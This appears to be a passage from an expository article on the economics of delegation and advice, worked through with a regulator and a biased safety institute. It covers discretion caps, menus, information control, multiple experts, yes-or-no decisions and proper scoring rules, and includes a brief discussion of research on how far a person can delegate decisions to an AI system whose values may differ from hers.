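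The remaining assumption is that the principal cannot take the decision back. Ottaviani describes delegation as a simple way for a principal to commit to decisions it will later regret. A regulator that could bind itself to follow every recommendation would do just as well as one that delegated, because the institute would recommend the level it wanted and the regulator would set it. Beforehand, both sides prefer such a commitment to advice. With a bias of 0.1, it reduces the regulator's loss from 0.0308 to 0.01 and the institute's from 0.0408 to zero. Both lose these gains if the regulator can reverse the decision, because delegation then becomes advice again. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

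## Setting limits on the expert's discretion

A regulator that can commit to leaving the institute's decisions alone can also commit to limiting them. In the uniform-quadratic case, the best limit is a single cap on strictness. With a bias of 0.1, a cap at 0.9 reduces the regulator's average loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087. With a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than deciding alone, but delegation with a cap at 0.7 is much better than either.

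### Every rule amounts to a menu

The regulator might prefer to keep the decision and publish a rule for turning the institute's reports into safeguards. If it has to follow the rule, this is equivalent to limited delegation. The institute knows the rule, so it sends the report that leads to the decision it likes best. In effect, it chooses among the decisions the rule can produce.

The regulator could commit to a rule that subtracts the bias, so that a report of r, between 0 and 1, leads to a decision of r − 0.1. Without commitment, subtraction fails because the two sides keep adjusting to each other. With commitment, the institute adjusts once, by adding 0.2 to the right level in its report. If the right level is 0.6, it reports 0.8 and gets the 0.7 it wants, as if there were no subtraction. The rule helps the regulator only by capping decisions at 0.9, because no report can exceed 1.

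A regulator that decides alone gives the institute a menu with one decision, 0.5, while full delegation puts every decision on the menu. The two-message report at a bias of 0.1 gives the institute a menu of 0.15 and 0.65. Jain and Roy point out that a regulator that can commit never does worse than one that only asks for a report, because it can commit to the same decisions.

### Where to put the cap

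Suppose the institute may choose any level up to a cap, c. It gets its favourite, θ + b, whenever the right level is below c − b, and the regulator then loses b². At higher levels it chooses c, and the regulator loses (c − θ)². Averaged over the whole scale, the regulator's loss is

b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

As the cap rises, this changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. Putting that value into the formula gives

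loss = b² − (4/3)b³

With b = 0.1, the cap of 0.9 binds when the right level is above 0.8. Those levels average 0.9, so the cap is what the regulator would choose if it knew only that the level was above 0.8. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives this as the condition for the best cap in a much wider class of cases. The condition also means that the regulator has no reason to go back on the cap when the institute chooses 0.9, so it needs commitment only for choices below the cap.

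| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Full delegation | Best mediated advice | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0158 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0533 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0700 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0800 | 0.0833 |

The cap makes little difference when the bias is small, but its effect becomes large as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, which is also the lowest level the institute ever wants. The institute then has no discretion left, and the regulator might as well decide alone.

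A cap that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. With b = 0.1, a cap at 1 still achieves half of the possible gain. A cap at 0.8 gives a loss of 0.0100, the same as no cap, and a cap at 0.7 gives a loss of 0.0153. A regulator unsure where to set the cap should err on the high side.

No other kind of limit helps in this case. A floor below 0.1 has no effect, and a higher one pushes the institute's decisions even further above the right level. (If the institute leaned towards lighter safeguards, the regulator would need a floor at b and no cap.) Forbidding a range in the middle makes the institute's errors more variable without making them smaller on average. If the regulator rules out everything between 0.4 and 0.6, an institute that wants 0.45 chooses 0.4, and one that wants 0.55 chooses 0.6. Over this range its decisions are still 0.1 too high on average, but the errors now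 vary from 0 to 0.2, and the average squared error rises from 0.0100 to 0.0133. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, uses this argument to show that the regulator should allow the decisions in any such gap, as long as each further step away from the right level does more harm than the last.

In 2009, Eugen Kováč and Tymofiy Mylovanov showed that a regulator can't improve on the cap with a lottery in the uniform-quadratic case, or in many other cases with squared losses. Randomness did help with advice, which became more informative when a mediator added random errors.

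### When a single range is not the best menu

Holmström proved in 1977 that a single range of permitted decisions is best in the uniform-quadratic case. Researchers later found that a single range is not always best if the expert's bias changes with the state or if some states are much more likely than others.

Melumad and Shibano considered experts whose bias changes steadily with the state. Suppose the institute dislikes extremes, so it wants 1/3 when the right level is 0 and 2/3 when the right level is 1. Its preference moves evenly in between, and it agrees with the regulator only at 0.5. Under full delegation, the regulator loses 0.0370. If the regulator permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the institute picks 0.25 when the right level is in the lower half and 0.75 when it is in the upper half, and the loss falls to 0.0208. Removing the moderate options the institute would prefer makes it act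 on what it knows. According to *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025), a two-item menu of this kind is best when the two sides disagree in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale and the regulator's preferred level moves more than twice as fast as the institute's.

Even if the bias is constant, a range can fail because of how the right level is distributed. In 2006, David Martimort and Aggey Semenov gave a sufficient condition for ruling this out. In Ball and Gao's version, also sufficient, the likelihood of a level may fall by a factor of no more than about 2.7 whenever the level rises by the size of the bias. A technology whose right level is always in the bottom or top 5% of the scale breaks this condition. With a bias of 0.1, offering the expert only two levels, 0.025 and 0.975, then serves the regulator as well as asking for advice, and far better than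 full delegation.

Alonso and Matouschek found exactly when a range is best, given squared losses and any pattern of bias, and showed that it is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. In 2013, Manuel Amador and Kyle Bagwell extended the theory to other kinds of losses, and they have applied it to trade agreements that cap tariffs. A range is therefore the natural starting point for a regulator that broadly agrees with its institute.

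Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo now give conditions that cover menus with gaps as well. They describe the resulting decisions as "escalators and stairs". On an escalator, the expert gets what it wants, and the decision rises smoothly with the state. On a stair, the decision stays the same over a range of states, and it jumps at the state where the expert is indifferent between two neighbouring stairs.

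In one example, a regulator limits how strict an institute can make safeguards. An index measures danger from 0 to 1, and the institute wants strictness to equal the index. The regulator wants no safeguards if the index is below 0.375, the strictest regime if it is above 0.625, and something in between otherwise. If every value of the index is equally likely, the regulator does best by letting the institute choose any strictness up to 0.073 or from 0.927 upwards, and forbidding the rest. The regulator leaves the institute a little discretion at each end because removing it would do the regulator more harm than good.

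### Closer preferences usually earn more discretion

In the uniform-quadratic case, the institute's usable range runs from b to 1 − b. The range shrinks as bias grows, from 80% of the scale at a bias of 0.1 to 40% at 0.3 and nothing at 0.5. Political scientists call this pattern, in which less biased experts get more discretion, the ally principle. It holds much more widely. Ball and Gao find that whenever a single cap is the best limit on an informed expert, a larger bias in every state means a lower cap.

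The cap can also change from year to year. In Jain and Roy's model, the spending agency's bias grows as the economic outlook improves, so the best fiscal rule ties the agency's discretion to the official forecast. If a boom makes the bias large enough, the agency gets no discretion. In their main numerical example, committing to such a rule cuts the treasury's average loss by about 72% compared with asking the agency for advice.

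The ally principle can fail when there are only a few possible states. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) changes only this feature of the uniform-quadratic case. Suppose the right level can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Up to a bias of 0.25, the regulator can offer those three decisions and get its own favourite every time, because the institute never prefers the next one up. At a bias of 0.3, the institute would choose 0.5 from that menu when the right level is 0. The regulator therefore raises the three decisions to 0.033, 0.567 and 1.033, which makes the institute just willing to choose the one intended for each state. The menu still has three items, and the top one is now stricter than the regulator could ever want. The regulator's average loss is only 0.0022, compared with 0.09 under full delegation.

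Anesi and Seidmann see a similar device in criminal trials. Jurors who can't agree on a murder charge may be tempted to compromise on a lesser one, so judges instruct them to convict only of an offence they agree took place. They also find that, with at least four possible states and an intermediate bias, the principal prefers some experts who can't tell all the states apart to one who can. An expert who has to gather its own information is a further exception, because a gap in the menu can give it a reason to gather that information.

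The regulator may also be unsure how biased the institute is. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, delegating with a cap at about 0.65 gives an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.125 without a cap. The best cap here is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, so a possible large bias lowers the cap by more than its probability suggests.

The regulator could instead offer two menus and let the institute choose between them, hoping that the choice reveals its bias. Tanner finds that this does not help when losses are squared or rise even more steeply. A single cap is then best, whatever the possible biases and their probabilities. If losses rise less steeply, two menus do better. In Tanner's example, a legislature does not know how zealous a committee of climate scientists is. It offers one menu with only moderate bills, and another that includes weaker and stronger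 bills but leaves out some in the middle. The less zealous committee chooses the menu with the extremes because it might want a weak bill. The zealous committee would never use the weak bills and dislikes the gap, so it chooses the moderate menu even though the cap is slightly lower.

### When the regulator has no reliable probabilities

All these menus depend on how likely each level is, which the regulator may not know at all for a new technology. He and colleagues suppose that the regulator knows only that the level is between 0 and 1, and wants to minimize its loss in the worst state.

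If the regulator has to choose a fixed menu, its lowest worst-case loss is b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Any menu that gives the institute a real choice leads, at some level, to a decision at least b too high, so the loss there is at least b². The only alternative is to fix the decision in advance. The best fixed decision is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1/4 if the level is 0 or 1. The regulator should therefore delegate if the bias is below 0.5 and decide alone if it is above.

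No cap can reduce the worst-case loss below b², but a cap at 1 − b doesn't increase it, because it holds the decision at most b too low. A regulator that guesses that all levels are equally likely can use this cap and never lose more than b², even if the guess is wrong. That is a good reason to prefer this cap to both full delegation and a tighter cap.

The regulator can lower its worst-case loss by choosing the menu at random. Suppose b = 0.5. With probability 1/3 the regulator sets 0.25 itself, and with probability 2/3 it lets the institute choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The regulator's loss is as follows:

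| Right level | If the regulator sets 0.25 | If the institute chooses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

No other level gives a higher average loss, so the worst case is 3/16 instead of 1/4. The fixed decision does well at low levels and badly at high ones, and the institute's discretion does the reverse.

The best random rule has a default that is always available, a gap above it that is always closed, and sometimes a higher range with a random floor and a random cap. The default is

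a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

and the worst-case loss is a₀². With b = 0.5, the default is 0.408, the institute may never choose anything between 0.408 and 0.592, and the worst-case loss is 0.166. The gap is there because even an institute that finds a level of 0 wants 0.5, and would abandon the default for anything closer to that.

He and colleagues show that the regulator can run this rule as an approval procedure. The regulator draws a floor at random and announces it. The institute either accepts the default or applies for more discretion, and a second lottery determines whether the application succeeds. If it does, the institute can choose any level between the floor and the cap. He and colleagues compare this with how firms wait for investment projects to show enough promise before committing much larger sums.

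Lotteries help much only when the bias is large. At a bias of 0.3, the best lottery lowers the worst-case loss from 0.0900 to 0.0815, but at 0.1 the reduction is about a millionth. A public regulator would also struggle to explain to a company that a lottery had set its safeguards. For modest biases, a fixed cap seems better even without reliable probabilities.

If the regulator knows only the largest possible bias, it should use the rule for that bias. He and colleagues prove that this rule is still best in the worst case, even if the bias varies with the level in some unknown way. Other kinds of partial knowledge change the answer. In work they cite by Hu and Li and by Jia, the principal knows the average state, and the best rule is again a range, though its endpoints are sometimes random.

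In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) independently reached the same solution for a constant bias, and the two teams then merged their work. The earlier paper covers a varying bias in more detail. If the institute nearly agrees with the regulator about mild dangers but overreacts to serious ones, the regulator gives it free choice at low levels, lotteries in the middle and a single common lottery at the top. If the institute reacts too little in both directions, the regulator has to randomise even at the level where both sides want the same thing, because a non-random decision there would be too attractive to an institute that should choose something more extreme.

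### Limiting the subject matter

A regulator can also limit which questions the institute decides. Suppose there are two questions, and the institute's bias is 0.05 on how to run safety tests and 0.4 on how strict the safeguards should be. The regulator's total loss is 0.1625 if it delegates both without limits, 0.0858 if it delegates the tests and decides the safeguards itself, and 0.0770 if it delegates both with the best cap on each. Delegating only the tests therefore achieves most of the reduction in loss that the best caps would, and the regulator doesn't have to work out where to set them.

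In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study this kind of limit for people who delegate to AI systems. In their model, a person is uncertain about the system's values and beliefs, both of which may differ from her own. They prove that if the range of possible decisions is rich enough, she should be willing to delegate all of them only if she would share the system's preferences once she learned its beliefs and values. Hardly any expert would meet this condition.

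Delegating only some decisions to a system requires much less of it than delegating all of them. In one example, a person thinks rain is as likely as not. The system's credence in rain is 60% on days when it will rain and 40% on days when it won't, so its credence is always on the correct side of 50% but much too close to it. Somebody will offer her a bet that wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. At x = 0.5, the system accepts only on rainy days and gains 0.25 on average, while she would expect to gain nothing by deciding alone. At x = 0.9, it always refuses, even on rainy days, when she would accept if she knew its credence. She loses nothing by delegating, though, because she would also refuse without the system. She can safely delegate every bet on rain, even though she would disagree with the system about some of them if she knew its credence.

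When one expert decides several questions, the principal might also link the limits, for instance by letting the institute be stricter on one question if it is more lenient on another. Alexander Frankel found in 2016 that such trade-offs can help when the principal knows how likely each state is. McGovern and colleagues find that they don't help when the principal knows neither these probabilities nor how the questions are related, provided that the disagreement follows the same pattern on each question. The principal can then set each limit separately.

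Herrmann and colleagues add that delegation can change which decisions arise. They call the options open to an agent its "reach". An AI system may be able to enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never face. She might do better not to delegate to a system whose reach brings worse problems, even if she would trust its choice on every one. Conversely, she might accept a system with somewhat different values because its reach brings better problems.

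## Checking whether asking would do better

Dessein's case for delegation assumes that one institute already knows the right level of safeguards, has a fixed bias and advises on a single decision. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the field, lists several remedies for biased advice besides delegation, including consulting several experts, dealing with the same expert repeatedly and using an expert who knows less. A regulator should check before delegating whether its situation differs from the one Dessein assumes in a way that favours asking.

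### Does the institute still have to do the research?

If the institute hasn't run its tests yet, handing it the decision will affect how hard it works. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that authority makes an expert work harder. In their model, the expert looks for the best of several projects, but the principal may also find out which project the principal prefers. If the principal can overrule the expert, some of the expert's work will be wasted, so the expert does less.

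Suppose a regulator values its own favourite project at 1 and the institute's favourite at 0.8 on average. The institute values the regulator's favourite at half of its own, and would find the answer 80% of the time if it worked without interference. If the regulator has a 50% chance of knowing the answer from experience, the institute finds it 40% of the time when the regulator keeps control and 60% when it delegates. The regulator can then expect 0.66 from keeping control and 0.68 from delegating. If its chance of knowing is 80%, it can expect 0.83 from keeping control and 0.80 from delegating. The regulator therefore does better to keep decisions on subjects it already knows well.

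Aghion and Tirole note an exception. If the institute knows of an option that suits it but harms the regulator, it could choose that option without doing any research. Delegation can then lead the institute to do less research, unless the regulator forbids that option.

Hidir and Migrow (2021) also find that delegation can increase effort when both sides do research. But Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, find that asking may often work better than delegating when information is costly, partly because a regulator can threaten to ignore an institute that has done too little work. This threat is weaker if the regulator has to explain to a court or a parliament why it ignored evidence. Asking also risks babbling. As *Optimally Biased Expertise* points out, an institute that expects the regulator to ignore it has no reason to do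 research.

Authority also affects what the institute studies. Suppose the regulator wants safeguards to match the danger to the public, while the institute wants them to match the blame it would face after an accident. If the institute makes the decision, it will study only the blame. But if it can only advise, the regulator will give little weight to advice based on that research. Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, find that the institute may then do better to learn exactly how dangerous the technology is and stay partly ignorant about the blame. It can choose its research so that, given what it knows, it wants the same safeguards the regulator would want and has no reason to exaggerate.

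In the main model, the regulator loses half as much by asking as by delegating. When the correlation between the two sides' preferred levels is 0.8, asking leaves the regulator with 20% of the loss it would have from doing nothing, and delegating leaves it with 40%. If the institute had studied only the blame, asking would have left the regulator with 47%, and delegating would have been better.

For this to work, the regulator must see what the institute studies, though not what it finds. The two sides must also agree, before any research, on what to do, which excludes a constant bias such as 0.1. Finally, extreme findings must be fairly common. If all levels are equally likely, an institute that has studied only its own interests can still convey at least three-quarters of what it knows, so it has little reason to study anything else.

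Before the research begins, the regulator should announce that it will ask the institute for advice. With a correlation of 0.5, its loss is then 50% of the loss from doing nothing, compared with 75% if it waits to see what the institute has studied before deciding whether to delegate.

Ball and Gao show that if the regulator delegates and leaves a gap in the menu to encourage research, the gap should surround the level the institute would choose if its tests failed. Suppose an unbiased institute would then choose 0.5, and the regulator forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6. Failure now adds 0.01 to both the institute's loss and the regulator's. An institute with a bias of 0.04 would choose 0.54, so the regulator can forbid everything between 0.44 and 0.64. Failure still adds 0.01 to the institute's loss, but if the institute settles for 0.44, the regulator loses only 0.0036.

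A slightly biased institute can therefore be better than an unbiased one if research isn't too expensive. In Ball and Gao's uniform-quadratic example, the best bias is at most about 0.045.

To apply these results, a regulator should find out how much of the research remains to be done and whether it can see the test plan. If the plan is public and the tests could produce big surprises, the regulator has good reason to ask the expert for advice. If the work is hidden and the regulator knows little about the subject, Aghion and Tirole's argument for delegation is stronger.

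### Can the regulator limit what the institute learns?

An institute that knows less may give more useful advice. Suppose its bias is 0.1, and the regulator designs a test that shows the institute only which fifth of the scale contains the right level. An institute that learns the level is between 0.4 and 0.6 estimates it at 0.5 and wants 0.6. The regulator sets 0.5 if the institute tells the truth and 0.7 if it claims the next band up. Both are 0.1 away from what the institute wants, so it has no reason to lie. An institute that knew the level was 0.59 would want 0.69 and would claim the higher band.

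The regulator's average loss is 0.0033, compared with 0.0308 if it asks a fully informed institute and 0.0100 if it delegates to one. Ivanov (2010) showed in *Informational control and organizational design* that this kind of control reverses Dessein's ranking when the two sides' preferences are fairly close. In the uniform-quadratic case, the institute is truthful as long as each pair of neighbouring bands has a combined length of at least 4b.

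A series of tests can do even better. In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015), the regulator starts at the top of the scale and works down. With a bias of 0.1, the first test could show whether the level is above 0.88, and later ones whether it is above 0.76, 0.64, 0.52, 0.4 and 0.2. When the institute reports a positive result, the regulator sets the midpoint of the band the tests have reached.

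The institute reports a positive result truthfully because later tests could only lead to lower decisions. After a negative result, it knows only that the level is below the cutoff, so falsely reporting a positive would probably lead to a decision much too high even for the institute. It would also lose the chance to learn more. With these six tests, the regulator's average loss is 0.0021.

| Bias | Delegating with the best cap | Asking after one test | Asking after very many tests |
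|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.0293 | 0.0193 | 0.0107 |

Ivanov applies this to weapons procurement. The US military knows how well a weapon works but wants a larger budget for it than Congress does. Congress could order field tests at fixed temperatures, starting with the hottest, and require a report after each one. But if each test is expensive, a single test with several bands may be better.

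In *Dynamic Informational Control* (2011), Ivanov finds that two rounds are enough for the principal to learn everything if the bias isn't too large. In this kind of procedure, the second test depends on the first report, so it can fail if the institute already has private information about whether the level is high or low. The fixed series of falling cutoffs doesn't have this weakness.

The institute may accept such limits if it would otherwise give advice with full information. With a bias of 0.1, the single test reduces the institute's average loss from 0.0408 to 0.0133. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, 2024) also finds cases where both sides gain when the expert knows less.

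This approach is realistic only if the regulator controls the samples, the data or the test protocol, and the institute has no other way to learn the answer. It won't work with an institute that helped build the technology or has studied it for years.

### Can other experts check the advice?

Two institutes with opposite biases can sometimes keep each other honest. Suppose both know that the right level is 0.6, but the strict one wants 0.7 and the lenient one wants 0.5. The regulator promises to follow the strict institute's figure, unless it is higher than the lenient institute's by less than 0.2. In that case, the regulator will set the level 0.2 above the lenient figure.

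If both tell the truth, the regulator sets 0.6. If the strict institute claims 0.7, the regulator sets 0.8, which is no closer to what that institute wants. If the lenient institute claims 0.5, the regulator sets 0.7, which is further from what it wants. Neither can gain by lying alone, and they can't gain by colluding unless one pays the other, because any change that helps one harms the other.

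Small measurement errors spoil this scheme. If the two honest figures differ slightly, the strict one will be higher about half the time, and the regulator will then have to set a level about 0.2 too high. Its average loss would be about 0.02, twice the loss from full delegation to one institute with a bias of 0.1. The regulator would also be tempted to break its promise, since figures of 0.60 and 0.61 are poor evidence that the right level is 0.80.

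In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied two experts who speak in turn to a principal who doesn't commit in advance to how they will use the advice. They found that consulting both experts helps if their biases are opposite, but if both are biased in the same direction, the principal does no better than by asking only the less biased one.

In 2002, Marco Battaglini showed that asking biased experts can work better when there are several questions to decide. Suppose the regulator has to set both safeguards and inspections. One institute wants safeguards 0.4 too strict but agrees with the regulator about inspections, and another is biased about inspections but agrees about safeguards. If both institutes know both answers, the regulator can ask each one only about the subject on which they agree. Each then tells the truth, because its answer can't affect the decision on which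 it is biased. Battaglini found that the regulator can divide up the questions in a similar way even if both institutes are biased on both subjects, as long as their biases point in different directions.

Collusion is a danger here. If each institute exaggerates by 0.2 on the other's behalf and the regulator believes them, each institute's loss falls from 0.16 to 0.08, while the regulator's rises from zero to 0.08.

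More experts can make up for noise. Ivanov cites a 2004 paper in which Battaglini showed that a principal can learn the state almost exactly from many imperfectly informed experts with different preferences. The thesis *Essays on strategic information transmission and contract theory* also reaches nearly full information with many experts, using a construction that, unlike earlier ones, still works after small changes to the model.

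A regulator can look for signs of collusion, such as shared funders, shared staff or joint projects. It can measure noise by giving the institutes samples whose properties it already knows and comparing their answers.

If there is only one institute, the regulator may be able to check its advice against later events and threaten to ignore it permanently if it lies. But carrying out that threat would hurt both sides, so they would be tempted to start talking again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) proves that the possibility of starting again keeps the principal from reaching the best outcome that repeated dealings could otherwise support.

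### Is the decision linked to another one?

A regulator can sometimes get better advice on one decision by giving the institute control of another. In *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, Alonso (2009) finds that this works when the two activities are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. Safeguards and inspections may be complements, because strict rules are worth more if somebody enforces them.

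Suppose the regulator's best levels of inspections and safeguards both rise with the danger, and each rises by half a unit for every unit increase in the other. The institute wants both levels to be set as if the danger were 20% greater than it is. If the regulator keeps both decisions, the institute would like it to overestimate the danger by 20%. If the institute controls inspections, it would like the regulator to overestimate the danger by only 12.5%. The regulator knows that the institute will inspect too much and makes safeguards stricter in response, so the institute has less need to exaggerate.

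Sharing control makes advice worse if the activities are substitutes, meaning that more of one reduces the need for the other. Safeguards and emergency crews may be an example. If each extra unit of one lowers the best level of the other by half a unit, an institute that controls the crews would like the regulator to overestimate the danger by 50%. The regulator relaxes the safeguards because it expects the institute to deploy too many crews, so the institute has more to gain by exaggerating.

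Better advice doesn't always make up for the loss of control over inspections. In Alonso's model, sharing control helps the regulator only if the conflict is mild and the expert is tempted to exaggerate the state. The regulator can test whether inspections and safeguards are complements by asking whether it would want more inspections if it had to make safeguards stricter. If so, and the institute tends to exaggerate slightly, the regulator could delegate the inspections and ask for advice on the safeguards.

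### Can the regulator study the conflict first?

The institute's bias may depend on something neither side knows yet. Suppose it agrees with the regulator if the technology stays obscure, but wants much stricter safeguards if the technology becomes famous, because an accident would then ruin its reputation. Before using the institute, the regulator could commission a public forecast of how famous the technology will become. Jain and Roy show that the value of such a forecast depends on what the regulator does next.

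The table gives the regulator's average loss in the uniform-quadratic case when the bias is equally likely to be zero or large. Without a study, the institute behaves as if it had the average bias. The study reveals the true bias to both sides.

| Arrangement | Bias 0 or 0.4, no study | Bias 0 or 0.4, study | Bias 0 or 0.6, no study | Bias 0 or 0.6, study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for advice | 0.0608 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 |
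| Delegating with the best cap | 0.0293 | 0.0373 | 0.0540 | 0.0417 |
| Full delegation | 0.0400 | 0.0800 | 0.0900 | 0.1800 |

For a regulator that asks, the most useful finding is that there is no conflict, because the institute will then reveal everything it knows.

A cap already handles small biases well, so a regulator that sets limits gains most from learning that the expert's bias is large, because it can then take the decision back. If the bias is either 0 or 0.6, the best study for this regulator reports a large bias in about 82% of the cases where it is large, and otherwise reports nothing. This reduces the loss to 0.0385. If the bias is either 0 or 0.4, a study that always reveals the bias leaves the regulator worse off than no study.

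A study can therefore change which arrangement is best. When the bias is 0 or 0.6, asking after a study is better than either form of delegation without one, although a cap combined with the best study is slightly better. The regulator should look for a fact that explains why the institute agrees with it only some of the time, and check whether anyone can forecast that fact before the institute reports.

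If every possible finding leaves some conflict, a regulator that asks may do better with a vaguer study. Jain and Roy find that the study should never leave the expected bias exactly at a point where the number of distinct messages the institute can credibly send is about to drop, such as 1/12 or 1/4. In their numerical examples, the best study of this kind reduces the regulator's loss by up to about 10%.

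The regulator can read the detailed forecast privately and publish only a broad category, because the institute's honesty depends on the conflict it expects from the published information. The regulator must commit to the categories before it sees the forecast.

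## Yes-or-no decisions and reported probabilities

Dessein's theorem applies only to decisions that can vary by degrees. Regulators often have only two options, such as licensing or refusing a drug, or allowing or blocking the release of an AI model. The expert's knowledge is then usually a probability, such as a 40% chance of a serious accident. With two options, delegation loses its advantage over advice, and the probability the expert reports may reveal little more than which option the expert wants.

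### Why a probability turns into a recommendation

Suppose an institute has some credence in an accident, and as far as the regulator knows, that credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The institute wants to block the technology if its credence is above 0.3, but the regulator would block it only if that credence is above 0.5. The value of blocking to the regulator is the institute's credence minus 0.5.

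If the institute honestly reports a credence of 0.4 and the regulator believes it, the regulator allows the technology. The institute prefers a block whenever its credence is above 0.3, so it would rather report 0.8, or any other number that leads to a block. When its credence is 0.3 or lower, it sends a report that leads to approval. The regulator therefore learns only whether the credence is above 0.3, however fine the reporting scale is.

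Blocking with a higher probability after a higher report doesn't help, because an institute that wants a block would always send the report most likely to produce one. In *Accept or Reject*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen use this argument to show that an uninformed principal gains nothing from allowing more than two messages.

Two messages are still useful. "Block" implies an average credence of 0.65 and "allow" implies an average of 0.15. These are on opposite sides of 0.5, so the regulator follows both recommendations and the outcome is the same as under delegation. It blocks 70% of the time and gains 0.15 on average when it does, or 0.105 overall.

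A regulator with a threshold of 0.7 ignores the same institute's advice and always allows the technology, because an average credence of 0.65 is too low to justify a block. If the regulator delegated, the institute would block 70% of the time at an average loss of 0.05 per block, so delegating would be 0.035 worse than never blocking. The table gives the regulator's average gain compared with never blocking.

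| Regulator's threshold | Deciding alone | Asking | Delegating | Knowing the exact credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.080 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.035 | 0.045 |

Asking is never worse than delegating here, provided the two sides avoid babbling. With two options, the regulator can only follow the recommendation or ignore it, and can't use the report to choose a level of its own. If it follows the recommendation, the institute gets its way and has told the regulator everything that matters for the institute's own choice.

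The regulator doesn't need much commitment either. If its threshold is 0.5 and it sees the institute block, it doesn't want to reverse the decision, because it learns only that the credence is above 0.3.

An institute that the regulator ignores would gain from committing in advance to a stricter rule for recommending a block. If the regulator's threshold is 0.7, the institute could commit to recommending a block only when its credence is above 0.4. That recommendation would then imply an average credence of 0.7, just enough for the regulator to follow it. Garfagnini and his co-authors find that an expert too biased to be believed does best by committing to act like the most biased expert the principal would still follow. The commitment has to be binding, because an institute with a credence of 0.35 would want to break it.

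### When the regulator has evidence of its own

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen study a principal who accepts or rejects a project of unknown quality. For example, a bank's underwriters decide on a loan that a loan officer wants to make. The expert, here the loan officer, has imperfect evidence about the project's quality. When the principal has independent evidence too, asking the expert for advice works better than delegating the decision.

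One of their numerical examples can be restated for the regulator. A technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The regulator gains 1 from blocking a dangerous one and loses 1 from blocking a safe one, so it wants to block if the chance of danger is above 50%. The institute gains 1.8 instead of 1 from blocking a dangerous one, so it wants to block above about 36%. Taken alone, each side's evidence is equally likely to put the chance of danger anywhere from 0 to 100%.

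If the regulator asks for a yes-or-no recommendation, it ignores the answer when its own evidence puts the chance of danger above 87.5%, where it always blocks, or below 37.5%, where it always allows. In between, it follows the institute's recommendation. The institute knows that its advice matters only in this middle range, where the regulator's evidence leans towards danger, so it recommends a block whenever its own evidence puts the chance of danger above 25%, well below its usual threshold of 36%.

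The regulator could instead look at its own evidence first and hand over the decision only when that evidence falls in the middle range. This gives the same result as a yes-or-no recommendation. Asking for a report with three grades does slightly better, because the regulator can combine a middling report with its own evidence. The institute can't tell which grades will lead to a block, so the finer scale regains some of its value.

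| Arrangement | Regulator's average gain |
|---|---|
| Delegating whatever its own evidence shows | 0.230 |
| Deciding alone | 0.250 |
| Blocking only if both sides vote to block | 0.287 |
| Asking for yes or no, or delegating only in the middle range | 0.297 |
| Asking for a report with three grades | 0.300 |
| Committing in advance to when it will follow a yes-or-no recommendation | 0.303 |

In the last arrangement, the regulator promises to follow the institute when its own evidence is between about 29% and 75%, and to block on its own above 75%. These limits are lower than the ones it would choose after the fact. They make the institute's advice matter in less alarming cases, so the institute raises its standard for recommending a block from 25% to about 34%. In this version of the model, a regulator that can commit never does best by always delegating, because that ignores its own evidence.

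### Paying for an honest probability

A court can't verify an institute's credence, but it can check whether an accident happened. A *scoring rule* rewards or fines an expert based on the probability it reported and what later happened. The rule is *proper* if an expert that cares only about its expected score can do no better than report its true credence, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse.

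If an expert is paid in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened, an expert with a credence of 60% would report 100%, so this rule isn't proper. The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is strictly proper. The expert pays a fine of (r − x)², where r is the report and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert with credence p that reports r expects to pay (r − p)² more than if it had reported p, so overstating by 0.1 raises the expected fine by 0.01.

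Scoring an expert's forecasts for accuracy is no longer enough to keep him honest if he also cares about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. The mayor can restore honesty by deducting from the forecaster's score whatever the choice of the hall is worth to the forecaster.

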